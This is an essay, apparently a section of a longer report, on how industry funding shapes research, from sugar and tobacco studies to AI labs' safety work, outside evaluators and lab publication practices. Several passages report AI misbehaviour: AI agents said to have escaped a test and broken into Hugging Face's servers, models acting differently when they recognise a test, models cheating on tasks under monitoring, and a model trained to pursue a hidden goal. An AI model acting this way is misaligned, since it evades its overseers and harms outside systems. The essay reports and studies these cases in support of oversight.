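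Many people took this as proof that the sugar industry had shifted the blame to fat, but historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer disagree. According to CUNY SPH's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018), they argue that the Harvard group had just completed a study, funded by the dairy industry, in which saturated fat raised cholesterol and sugar had little effect. The result dismayed the dairy industry. The sugar industry heard about it and paid the same scientists to review the literature.

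Kearns, Schmidt and Apollonio (2018) answered in *The sugar industry's influence on policy* that the reviewers had applied a double standard to the evidence on sugar, whatever they believed beforehand. The three also said they had not concluded that the review changed the course of nutrition policy. Johns and Oppenheimer replied that nobody had shown the review would have come out differently without the sugar industry's funding.

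Even if Johns and Oppenheimer are right about the scientists' honesty, they describe something close to industrial selection. The sugar industry found researchers who already thought sugar was fairly harmless and paid them to write more. This may not have made much difference to the field, since the American Heart Association had already advised people to eat less saturated fat. The dairy industry's experience suggests that sponsors can choose badly, at least when they pay for an experiment whose result nobody knows yet.

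A project on tooth decay is a clearer example of a sponsor choosing the question. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* describes how the sugar foundation contributed $12,000 between 1967 and 1970 to research on enzymes to break up dental plaque and a vaccine against tooth decay. Chocolate and confectionery makers paid most of the project's $120,000 annual cost. Either invention would have let people keep eating sugar. Both would also have been useful, though scientists at the US government's dental institute had suggested by 1962 that controlling decay would take something other than a vaccine. The foundation also ended an animal study without publishing its results, according to *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies*, but that is more an example of sponsors influencing which results are reported than which questions are studied.

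Food companies funded supporters of both the fat theory and the sugar theory, and the influence of such rival sponsors may partly cancel out. AI labs compete for customers, but they might all lose sales if researchers found that advanced AI in general was too dangerous to deploy. None of them has a commercial reason to pay for that research the way a butter company might pay for research on sugar.

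### The price of a new topic

A funder could also pay scientists to change topics, but this seems expensive. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers studied grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which lets scientists propose their own projects but also invites applications on topics it has chosen. Myers compared those topics with scientists' earlier work to estimate how much money it takes to get them to apply for grants further from their usual research. Even a small change of direction took a substantial amount.

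This helps explain why a company would select researchers instead of trying to convert them. If it wants more studies that use a certain method, the cheapest way to get them is usually to fund people who already use it. This also suggests that announcing a grant program is unlikely to fill a neglected area of AI safety quickly. However, Myers found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the grants' extra cost.

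The length of a grant can also affect which questions researchers choose. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso's 2011 paper *Incentives and Creativity* compared 73 biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career prizes. HHMI appoints people for five years, reviews them fairly leniently the first time and lets them change direction. The comparison group depended mainly on NIH grants, which fund specific projects and are harder to renew after a failure.

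Azoulay and colleagues weighted the comparison group to resemble the HHMI scientists and compared how each group's output changed over time. They estimated that HHMI support increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, as expected if they were taking bigger risks. Changes in their papers' topics suggested that they were exploring new questions.

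HHMI also gives its scientists a lot of money and prestige, so patience may not fully explain the result. But the result fits the heart-drug case, in which a test that took weeks displaced one that took years. An AI lab that must impress customers or investors every few months would similarly tend to prefer safety questions with quick answers.

### AI papers that companies pay for

There is less evidence on AI itself. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences and used the acknowledgments to identify who had funded them. The share with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then slipped to 9% in 2022, the last year they covered. For 2018 to 2022 they report these citation counts:

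| Funding acknowledged | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public or nonprofit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

The typical company-funded paper thus had about twice as many citations as the typical paper with other funding. Gnewuch and Ruas also report a larger gap, with 12% of company-funded papers having a high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with no funding. These percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. A group's h-index is the largest number h for which h of its papers have at least h citations each.

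Dividing the h-index by the number of papers favors small groups. Suppose a group has 100 papers, one with a single citation, one with two, and so on up to 100. Its h-index is 50, or 50% of the number of papers. A group with two papers at each of those citation counts is cited just as much per paper, but its h-index is only 67, or about 34% of its 200 papers. Since the company-funded group is by far the smallest, the medians are a fairer comparison.

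Gnewuch and Ruas also describe company-funded research as insular. The share of citations that company-funded papers give to other company-funded papers is about two percentage points above the average for the three funding groups. But papers with public or nonprofit funding and papers with no funding both favor their own group more strongly. Gnewuch and Ruas also report a recency bias, but it is small. Company-funded papers cite work that is 4.79 years old on average, compared with 4.92 years for papers with other funding, a gap of about seven weeks.

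Of the company-funded papers, 31% were about language and 27% about computer vision. Papers with public or nonprofit funding drew more on theory. These categories are too broad to show whether companies neglect safety research, or which kinds they neglect. The data also end before the recent growth in AI spending and omit work that labs publish only on their own websites or don't publish.

Companies may fund researchers who were already doing better work. Gnewuch and Ruas do not test this explanation, but they note that companies often recruit academics with established citation networks, which fits it. Public funders also choose among applicants, which may partly explain why papers with public or nonprofit money have more citations than papers with none.

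A proper test would follow the same researchers before and after they received company money, much as Azoulay and colleagues did for HHMI funding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI researchers averaged 60 citations per paper before company funding and 86 after it, while similar researchers who never received any went from 58 to 80. The funded group's lead would have grown from two citations to six, so only about four of the six could be due to the money.

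Whatever the cause, funding is a weak predictor of how many citations a paper will get. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, which they interpret as funding explaining 13.3% of the variation. But the share explained is the square of the correlation, or about 1.8%.

Funders who chose only the best researchers could still change a field's agenda if those researchers shared certain interests. But that does not explain why companies dropped Winkle when his tests became more rigorous, and it is an unlikely reason for food companies to fund four times as many projects on exercise as on processed food. For AI, citation counts alone cannot separate the two explanations, since a paper can attract citations because it is good or because a company gave its authors more computing power.

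### Useful work that only a company will fund

Industry also pays for valuable research that might not otherwise happen. Meta created PyTorch, a free software library that AI researchers everywhere use to build models, and the paper introducing it is among the highly cited company papers. A university department would struggle to justify years of software engineering on that scale. Industry-funded researchers can also help correct a biased field. In the heart-drug case, many scientists with industry funding played leading roles in the trial that exposed the danger.

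Johns and Oppenheimer think it is a mistake to "demonize, almost as a reflex" scientists who take private money. The ten-group example partly supports them. When the company tripled the output of the groups it favored, the share of studies that found the harm fell, but the number that found it rose from six to ten. Readers who counted studies without looking at the methods would be misled, but a reader who knew how sensitive each method was would learn more from the larger set. If neither method ever gave a false alarm, the ten positive findings would prove that the harm was real.

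Myers's result also supports the defense a little. If established scientists rarely change topics for money, a company that funds work on its own products may not draw many of them away from other questions. Students are probably easier to attract because they have not yet invested years in a topic. If company-funded groups can take on more students, other questions could lose researchers over a generation.

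Research on the questions companies leave out therefore depends largely on other funders. Public and nonprofit funders supported about half of the conference papers that Gnewuch and Ruas studied, roughly five times the companies' share. They could support much of this research, at least where it does not need the largest models, if they did not simply reward the researchers whom companies had already made productive.

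## How a payer affects what gets tested and reported

A company that pays for research can influence which questions are studied, what the results are, and whether anyone reports them. A scientist who tests a product for the company that sells it has a conflict of interest, meaning that a secondary interest, such as income, could distort their professional judgment, whether or not it does. This definition draws heavily on the political theorist Dennis Thompson's 1993 writing about doctors' finances.

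A judge who owns shares in a company on trial has a conflict of interest, even if the judge would have ruled fairly. Courts expect the judge to step aside, without implying wrongdoing, because nobody else can check whether the shares influenced a ruling, and the judge may not know either. An AI lab that tests its own models has the same kind of conflict, and so does an outside evaluator who hopes the lab will invite them back.

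### The funding effect in medicine

Drug trials provide the best measurements of the funding effect, the tendency of sponsored studies to favor the sponsor. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, an organization that pools medical evidence. It found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favorable results and 1.34 times as likely to reach favorable conclusions. If 50% of the other studies had favorable results and 50% had favorable conclusions, the figures for sponsored studies would be about 64% and 67%.

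Careless methods do not seem to explain the gap. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard quality checks, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. But a company can pass those checks and still compare its drug with too low a dose of a rival's, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Companies may also mainly sponsor trials of drugs they already have good reason to think work, which would explain part of the gap without any bias.

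Barnes and Bero's *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998) found a much larger gap among reviews of passive smoking. Of 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). After adjusting for review quality and several other factors, Barnes and Bero estimated that the odds of a "not harmful" conclusion were 88 times higher for authors with tobacco ties. Odds ratios look dramatic when percentages are near 0 or 100, and the percentages here differ by a factor of about seven.

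These reviewers could all read the same published studies, so unpublished trials cannot explain why they disagreed. Tobacco companies may have sought out scientists who already doubted the danger, which would be industrial selection. Such selection would mislead readers as badly as bribery would, since authors with tobacco ties wrote about three quarters of the reviews that found no harm.

### Study design and access to data

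Technology companies have more control over research than drug companies do, because they also own most of the data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared the significance thresholds used in several studies involving Meta. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value, the probability of a result at least that large if there were no real effect, is below 0.05.

A Meta study of benefits to users' well-being counted results as significant at p-values of up to 0.1. Meta's studies of whether Facebook raised voter turnout used the usual 0.05. But when Meta and academics studied possible harms around the 2020 US election, they used a stricter test that adjusts for the number of effects examined. They estimated that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015. The adjustment raised this to 0.076, so they did not count the effect as significant,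 though it would have counted under the 0.1 threshold in the well-being study.

The adjustment is good practice because without it, a team that tests for 20 effects, none of them real, has a 64% chance of finding at least one with a p-value below 0.05. The academics may well have wanted the stricter test for that reason, and comparing a few studies cannot show that anyone at Meta chose the thresholds to flatter the company. Still, a reader who saw only which results were significant would think Facebook's benefits were better established than its harms, partly because of the thresholds.

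Other design choices can hide a harm more thoroughly. In many experiments, participants leave a social network for a few weeks, which may be too short to undo harm that built up over years. During the 2020 election study, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content and did not disclose them when the first papers came out. The measures reduced that content, so the study may have missed harms that users faced at other times.

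A company can also limit what outsiders find by choosing which data to share. Meta's own researchers found that 10.5% of the content shown to teenagers with body-image problems was close to material on eating disorders, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. Meta is now giving data on teenage users to four outside labs, but it does not let them request the specific content those teenagers saw, so they cannot check that finding.

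Companies sometimes give researchers bad data. Academics in an earlier program waited almost two years for data from Meta and had written several papers before anyone noticed that many users were missing from it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that Meta did this on purpose, but they think companies have little incentive to share data quickly and correctly, which would produce the same delays and errors.

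### Internal review and publication

A company's own researchers often discover a harm before anyone else can, and usually need permission to publish what they find. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents that they said showed the company hiding research on risks to children using its virtual-reality headsets. They said that Meta had deleted evidence and that its lawyers had told researchers not to collect some kinds of data. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy. Leaks like this show that companies hide some research, but can't be used to work out how much.

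Selective publishing is harder to detect because every published result may be true. Facebook employees reported that one intervention had substantially reduced hate speech, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no paper by Facebook about an intervention that failed. If a company tests ten useless measures, each at the 0.05 level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will seem to work. If the company publishes only that one, outsiders will see a success.

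AI labs have become more careful about what they publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and now required researchers to convince several colleagues before publishing. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had grown especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rival models. Google DeepMind said it was updating its policies while preserving its teams' ability to publish.

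A six-month delay would slow other safety researchers somewhat. A rule against unflattering comparisons would do more damage, because the public would hear about a model's weaknesses only when a competitor or another outsider found them. However, the newspaper relied partly on former employees, and it is unclear how often the company blocked a paper for making such comparisons.

Accounts from other labs differ even within one company. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post, collects several. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote that most of the company's safety work went unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said OpenAI published most of its research on extreme risks, but Steven Adler, who had left, recalled resistance to papers that drew attention to such risks. An Anthropic employee said the company would publish safety research even at a commercial cost,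 though it did not publish everything. Each person saw only part of a lab, and they may have been counting different kinds of work.

Labs have good reasons not to publish some safety research. Instructions for getting past a model's safeguards would help criminals, and a method for understanding a model may help a rival build a stronger one. Researchers may not have time to write up every result. But a lab could also hide a safety technique because outsiders would ask why the lab had not paid to use it, or hide a problem because the lab had no solution. The lab could publicly give the same explanation in all of these cases.

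Someone outside the lab's product business therefore needs to see the withheld work. A time limit also helps separate the cases, at least for flaws a lab can repair. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants assessors to give it time to fix what they find before they publish. Such delays are common in computer security, where they protect users only until a repair is released.

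### The Gujarat experiment

A company that hires outsiders to check its work is also their client. Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required heavily polluting plants to have private auditors measure their emissions every year and report them to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported too much pollution could expect to lose the customer.

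*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that tested a different system. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new rules, while the other 240 continued as before.

Under the new rules, plants no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated the readings at a random sample of the plants, so auditors who made up numbers risked being caught. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

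Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied.

Emissions also fell at plants in the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Auditors reported higher readings, though, because they had become more honest, so an official who looked only at the audit reports would have concluded that the reform had made pollution worse.

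Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the rules mattered more than the auditors' characters. But the experiment changed assignment, payment and checking together, so it cannot show how well any of them would work alone. With central payment but no repeat measurements, for example, an auditor might still invent the numbers without leaving the office.

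### Evaluators who need access to the lab

Several AI evaluators already refuse the kind of payment that corrupted the Gujarat audits. METR, a nonprofit that tests whether developers could lose control of AI agents, takes no funding from AI companies, though it uses a lot of free access to their models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues instead in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should receive fair pay for their work. The Gujarat auditors became more honest while earning fees, so pay is not necessarily a problem if the company under review does not control it.

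Even an unpaid evaluator needs access that only the lab can give. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR says that it needs strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected both the design of the project and smaller decisions. For example, it let companies withdraw quietly and set "a relatively high bar" for which redactions it would dispute. METR had no reason to exaggerate this influence, so its account is good evidence that the need for access can affect a report even without payment.

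OpenAI's latest arrangement with evaluators has similar limits. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and in September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit, said publicly that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

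Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on whether OpenAI's tests catch problems such as deception. OpenAI pays for the computing power but pays Transluce no fee. It approves which Transluce staff may take part, decides on requests for more access and may ask Transluce to redact confidential information. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish any results about such models. Labs' strongest models are often internal, so the public could miss the most important findings.

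Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Apollo has similar protections. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a four-month project for six people, who may say publicly how the conditions limited their work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. But Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

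Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time. It also said evaluators could ask to speak to employees it had not approved in advance.

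The prospect of future money can also create a conflict of interest for an evaluator. Mowshowitz mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Even so, an evaluator whose owners could one day sell it to the lab has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

### Could AI labs copy Gujarat?

Random assignment works best with many interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and a standard way to measure soot, but only a handful of groups can test the largest AI models, and they specialize. Assigning a group that studies a model's internal workings to check a lab's security would waste its skills. A lottery among qualified groups might still work for more routine tests.

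Measurements are also harder to repeat for AI models than for factory emissions. A second team can put its own instrument in the same chimney, but researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a model would deceive its developers, and models may behave differently when they recognize a test. The second team would also need the lab's permission. Measurable abilities are easier to check, as a dispute over a mathematics test showed.

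The research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, in November 2024. The next month, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them. Earlier models had solved no more than 2%. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the test, which surprised some of the mathematicians who had written its problems. OpenAI owned the problems and had access to most of the solutions. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from revealing this earlier and that it should have negotiated harder for openness. OpenAI employees said they had not used the problems to develop o3.

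The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it. OpenAI had used a different version and more computing power for its own result, so the lower score does not prove that anyone cheated. Epoch also arranged to withhold the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI. If those problems are as difficult as the rest, a model that scored 25% on the rest should solve about 12 of them. It would solve five or fewer by chance less than 1% of the time, so a score that low would be a warning that solutions to the other problems had leaked into its training.

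Central payment is the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a fund that would select and pay evaluators, with AI companies contributing perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. At that rate, Meta would contribute about $17 million for the third quarter of 2026 if all its capital spending that quarter counted. The plan would also rotate evaluators who work with only one company and give evaluators a protected way to report interference.

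Such a fund would stop labs from choosing a lenient evaluator, but it would do much less to give evaluators access unless a law or binding agreement also required labs to provide it. Gujarat's plants had to submit to audits, and the regulator could punish those that broke the pollution limits. An AI lab that agrees to an assessment voluntarily can decline the next one, and it may have little to fear from a bad report except embarrassment.

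### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on a lab's employees, who know where to look. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI why it had provided data for only a limited period, and whether it had refused any request from METR or Redwood Research, another safety group involved in the review.

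In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak was told he was fired over how he had communicated with METR. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure AI systems can still be monitored, and the three said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

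OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Any company may need to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and an AI lab has secrets that could be dangerous if leaked. But OpenAI did not say what information the researchers had shared, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was enforcing a reasonable rule or punishing them for candor it found inconvenient.

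The effect on colleagues may be similar either way. An employee who hears that someone lost a job over contact with an evaluator, but not what that person did wrong, has reason to say less to evaluators. The three researchers said they feared this. OpenAI could reduce the risk by stating precisely what employees may tell an evaluator. Its November arrangements partly do this, but approving employees in advance also lets the company influence whom evaluators hear from.

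METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality, from public information to material that only a few of its own staff may see. This system lets a lab share secrets with an outside evaluator while keeping them protected, but it does not settle who decides what eventually becomes public.

### What disclosure can fix

Disclosing a conflict of interest lets readers discount a result if they know by how much. Suppose a reader thinks a new safety method has a 50% chance of working. An independent study would report success 80% of the time if the method works and 20% if it doesn't, while a sponsored study would report success 90% of the time if it works and 40% if it doesn't. A favorable result should then make the reader 80% confident that the method works if the study was independent, but only about 69% confident if it was sponsored. The sponsored studies in this example are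 1.3 times as likely to be favorable, which is roughly what Lundh and colleagues found for drugs.

Readers rarely have such figures, and for AI safety research nobody has measured them. Disclosing a conflict of interest can also backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were too high. When they had to reveal this, they exaggerated more, and the guessers did not discount their advice enough to make up for it.

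Many researchers do not disclose their funding. Fewer than a quarter of the passive-smoking reviews named a funding source. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted more than a thousand people listed on Meta's research blog as recipients of grants or fellowships, but found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged money from the company. These figures do not give a rate of nondisclosure, because one recipient may write ten papers and another none. The team also found papers in which researchers named a company as a funder but declared no competing interests.

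Even complete disclosure of funding doesn't reveal studies a company never published or data it never shared. Medicine partly addresses this problem with public registers, where researchers describe a trial before they run it so that others can notice if the results never appear. AI labs could register major safety tests the same way and keep dangerous details confidential. A company could still run a test privately first and register it only if the result looked good, which is why Bak-Coleman and colleagues want independent supervision of the whole research process.

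## Selling AI to businesses and consumers

OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their revenue by selling access to their models, so what customers will pay for affects which safety problems are profitable to solve. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, software developers usually pay according to how much text a model reads and writes, and large companies often negotiate contracts that also cover security and support.

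Subscriptions, usage fees and contracts with large companies all reward a lab for reliable models in the long run, but their short-run incentives differ. If a model gets something wrong and a subscriber asks again, the lab pays for computing twice and earns nothing extra. A developer who pays by use pays for both attempts, so the lab profits from the mistake until the developer switches to a better model. A large company can test a model and ask for guarantees before signing, so the lab needs a reliable model to win the contract.

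### Who bears the cost of a failure

Security also helps labs sell to businesses, which won't send confidential documents and code to a lab if they expect leaks. Some of the measures that protect this data also make it harder for criminals or foreign governments to steal the model, which protects people who aren't the lab's customers.

Customers care less about whether a model refuses dangerous requests. A company that puts a chatbot on its website will pay for one that doesn't insult visitors or advise them to break the law. But it would probably never find out if the same model helped a stranger design a biological weapon, and it would soon notice if the model refused harmless questions about biology. Sales alone therefore give a lab more reason to prevent embarrassing answers than catastrophic ones.

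Whether a business will pay for a safety check depends partly on who bears the cost of a failure. Suppose a bank uses AI to screen loan applications, with a 10% chance each year of a serious failure that would cost the bank $1 million and wrongly rejected applicants $9 million. A safety check that halved this chance would save the bank an average of $50,000 a year and applicants $450,000. If the check cost $200,000 a year, the bank would not buy it, and an AI lab would have little reason to develop it. If the law made the bank compensate the applicants, the check would save the bank the full $500,000, and the bank would have a financial reason to buy it.

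Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticizes a similar gap in Anthropic's prospectus, which describes harms to other people mainly as possible costs to the company. Chakravorti compares the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks compiled with the charity Oxfam. The register describes harms to people in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and to Kenyan workers whose job labeling toxic content was traumatic. Anthropic did not make the systems in these examples, and a prospectus is meant to inform investors, so the omissions are not very surprising. Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic publish a second document about risks to the public.

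### Eighty papers from three labs

If sales shape a lab's research agenda, the lab should do more of the safety research that improves its products. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to the category that fitted it best. The last column of the table below summarizes how they thought each kind of research would affect a company's products.

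| Kind of research | Papers | Share | Effect on products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | Makes models much more helpful |
| Interpretability (understanding a model's inner workings) | 19 | 24% | May help engineers design better models |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | 13% | Allows use in higher-stakes work |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | May show how to make models more capable |
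| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | Could limit what AI agents can do |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | Makes answers more dependable |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | Little in the near future |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% | Little, apart from allowing wider use |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% | Little |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | Helps AI agents work together |
| Controlling untrusted AI | 0 | 0% | Little, apart from allowing wider use |

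Besides usefulness, Delaney and colleagues considered two other incentives. Safety research can improve a company's reputation with customers and recruits, and it can help the company comply with regulation.

Safety research on human feedback has the clearest commercial benefit. In the best-known method, people rate a model's answers and the lab trains the model to produce more of what they prefer. Researchers developed this method for safety, but it also made chatbots far more useful. Even in this area, Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favor methods that already work over speculative ones, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge.

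Model organisms of misalignment are AI systems that researchers deliberately build with a dangerous trait, such as deceptiveness, to study it, much as biologists study mice. Delaney and colleagues thought companies had reason to avoid this work because it could alarm the public, encourage regulation and help someone prove in court that a company had known its products might be unsafe. Anthropic has since given some support to the last point by warning investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

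Companies also have a weak incentive to prevent failures caused by several AI systems interacting. If trading programs from four companies together crash a market, it may be unclear which company is to blame. A company that paid for research on preventing such crashes would then share the benefit with the other three.

But the paper counts only loosely match these incentives. Honest AI would be very valuable to customers, yet the labs published only three papers on it, perhaps because they kept commercially useful results to themselves. They published 19 on interpretability, which has a less direct commercial payoff. Delaney and colleagues credit Anthropic with 12 of those, so the high count may reflect its founders' interests rather than customer demand.

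### Problems with the count

Missing even a few papers could greatly change the shares of the small categories. Three more papers on model organisms would have raised their share from 1% to about 5%. Delaney and colleagues had already corrected their study once, after finding that a coding error had left out relevant papers. The corrected version still gives the number of interpretability papers as 17 in one place and 19 in another.

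The count of zero papers on multi-agent safety is especially misleading, as Delaney and colleagues acknowledge. Google DeepMind had developed Melting Pot, a test of how well AI agents cooperate, but the search only included papers with certain safety-related words in their titles. The search also missed papers whose first author worked elsewhere, unless a lab's website linked to them.

The count also leaves out unpublished research, and labs have more reason to withhold robustness work than interpretability work because robustness work could help attackers. A lab could therefore appear to favor interpretability even if it spent the same amount on both.

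### How the forecast turned out

Predictions test the incentives better than explanations of past patterns do, because it is easy to find a commercial reason for a pattern after seeing it. Delaney and colleagues expected somewhat more research on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning. They did not expect companies to become much more interested in model organisms, multi-agent safety or safety by design (building AI on fundamentally safer principles).

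They seem to have been right about control, which means limiting the damage a model can do even if it works against its developer. In March 2025 OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, in which one model reads another's written reasoning to catch it cheating on tasks. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, from the next month, treats monitoring and restricted access as a second line of defense in case training fails to make a model safe.

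Delaney and colleagues' forecast was too pessimistic about model organisms. They had said Anthropic might continue such work despite incentives not to, but OpenAI took it up too. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic trained a model to pursue a secret goal and asked four teams to identify the goal. Three succeeded. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI trained models on bad advice in narrow subjects and studied why they then behaved badly in general.

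Labs' commercial incentives may have changed as they began selling AI agents that work for hours without supervision. A business that gives an agent access to its email has a reason to care whether the agent would deceive it. But researchers' curiosity and worry could explain the new papers on deception equally well.

Multi-agent safety has also received some attention. Google DeepMind's *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) discusses the risk that many limited agents could together achieve what none could alone, and proposes rules for the markets where they would interact. Safety by design fits the forecast better, since some of its largest funding has come from outside the labs, including £59 million from a British government agency. But a few examples can't show how the shares have changed, which would require repeating the count with the same rules.

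### Research on AI in use

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) think the labs neglect a different set of problems, the harms that appear once people are using AI. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, they collected generative AI papers that five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. With the help of an AI model, they classified 1,178 of these papers as research on safety and reliability.

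They then searched all the generative AI papers, not only the safety ones, for words related to high-risk topics such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and false answers. Of the companies' 1,527 papers, 67 (4%) dealt with these topics, compared with 217 of the universities' 3,578 (6%). In these totals, credit for joint papers is divided among the authors' institutions.

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" such risks. But if the five companies had matched the universities' rate, they would have published about 93 of these papers in just over five years instead of 67. University researchers, who don't sell AI, also rarely wrote about these topics, so commercial incentives cannot be the whole explanation. Strauss and colleagues point out that outside researchers have little data on how people use AI products, whereas companies have plenty and may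 not want to publicize what it shows.

The mix of topics fits commercial incentives better than the total does. Papers on accuracy, including false answers and coding errors, made up 1.6% of the companies' output and 0.8% of the universities'. Papers on misinformation made up 0.5% and 1.5%, respectively. False answers annoy paying customers, while misinformation mostly harms other people. However, the company shares are based on only 24 papers on accuracy and eight on misinformation. Companies also published relatively little on medicine, even though hospitals are potential customers.

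Keyword searches are a crude way to find such papers. The finance search counted any abstract that mentioned finance, so it could include a paper on predicting share prices. Only 18% of the finance papers were about safety or reliability. The medical search looked for words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it could miss a study of diagnosis that used none of them. The headline total is 9,439 generative AI papers, but the breakdown lists only 8,261. The difference is 1,178, so the total seems to count the safety papers twice. The 4% and 6% figures do not depend on that total.

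Companies in this sample devoted 16% of their papers to safety and reliability, compared with 12% for universities. Strauss and colleagues object mainly to the choice of questions. They think the labs concentrate on testing and training models before release, partly for commercial reasons and partly because many of their researchers worry about human extinction. Delaney and colleagues were concerned that labs might do too little research on some of the most extreme risks. Both could be right, because a customer has little reason to pay for research on propaganda campaigns aimed at strangers or on models that might deceive their developers years from now.

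### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

Nobody can tell from a lab's papers how much it spends on safety, but at least people inside the company can check whether it keeps a promise of computing power. OpenAI pledged 20% of its 2023 computing power to its superalignment team over four years.

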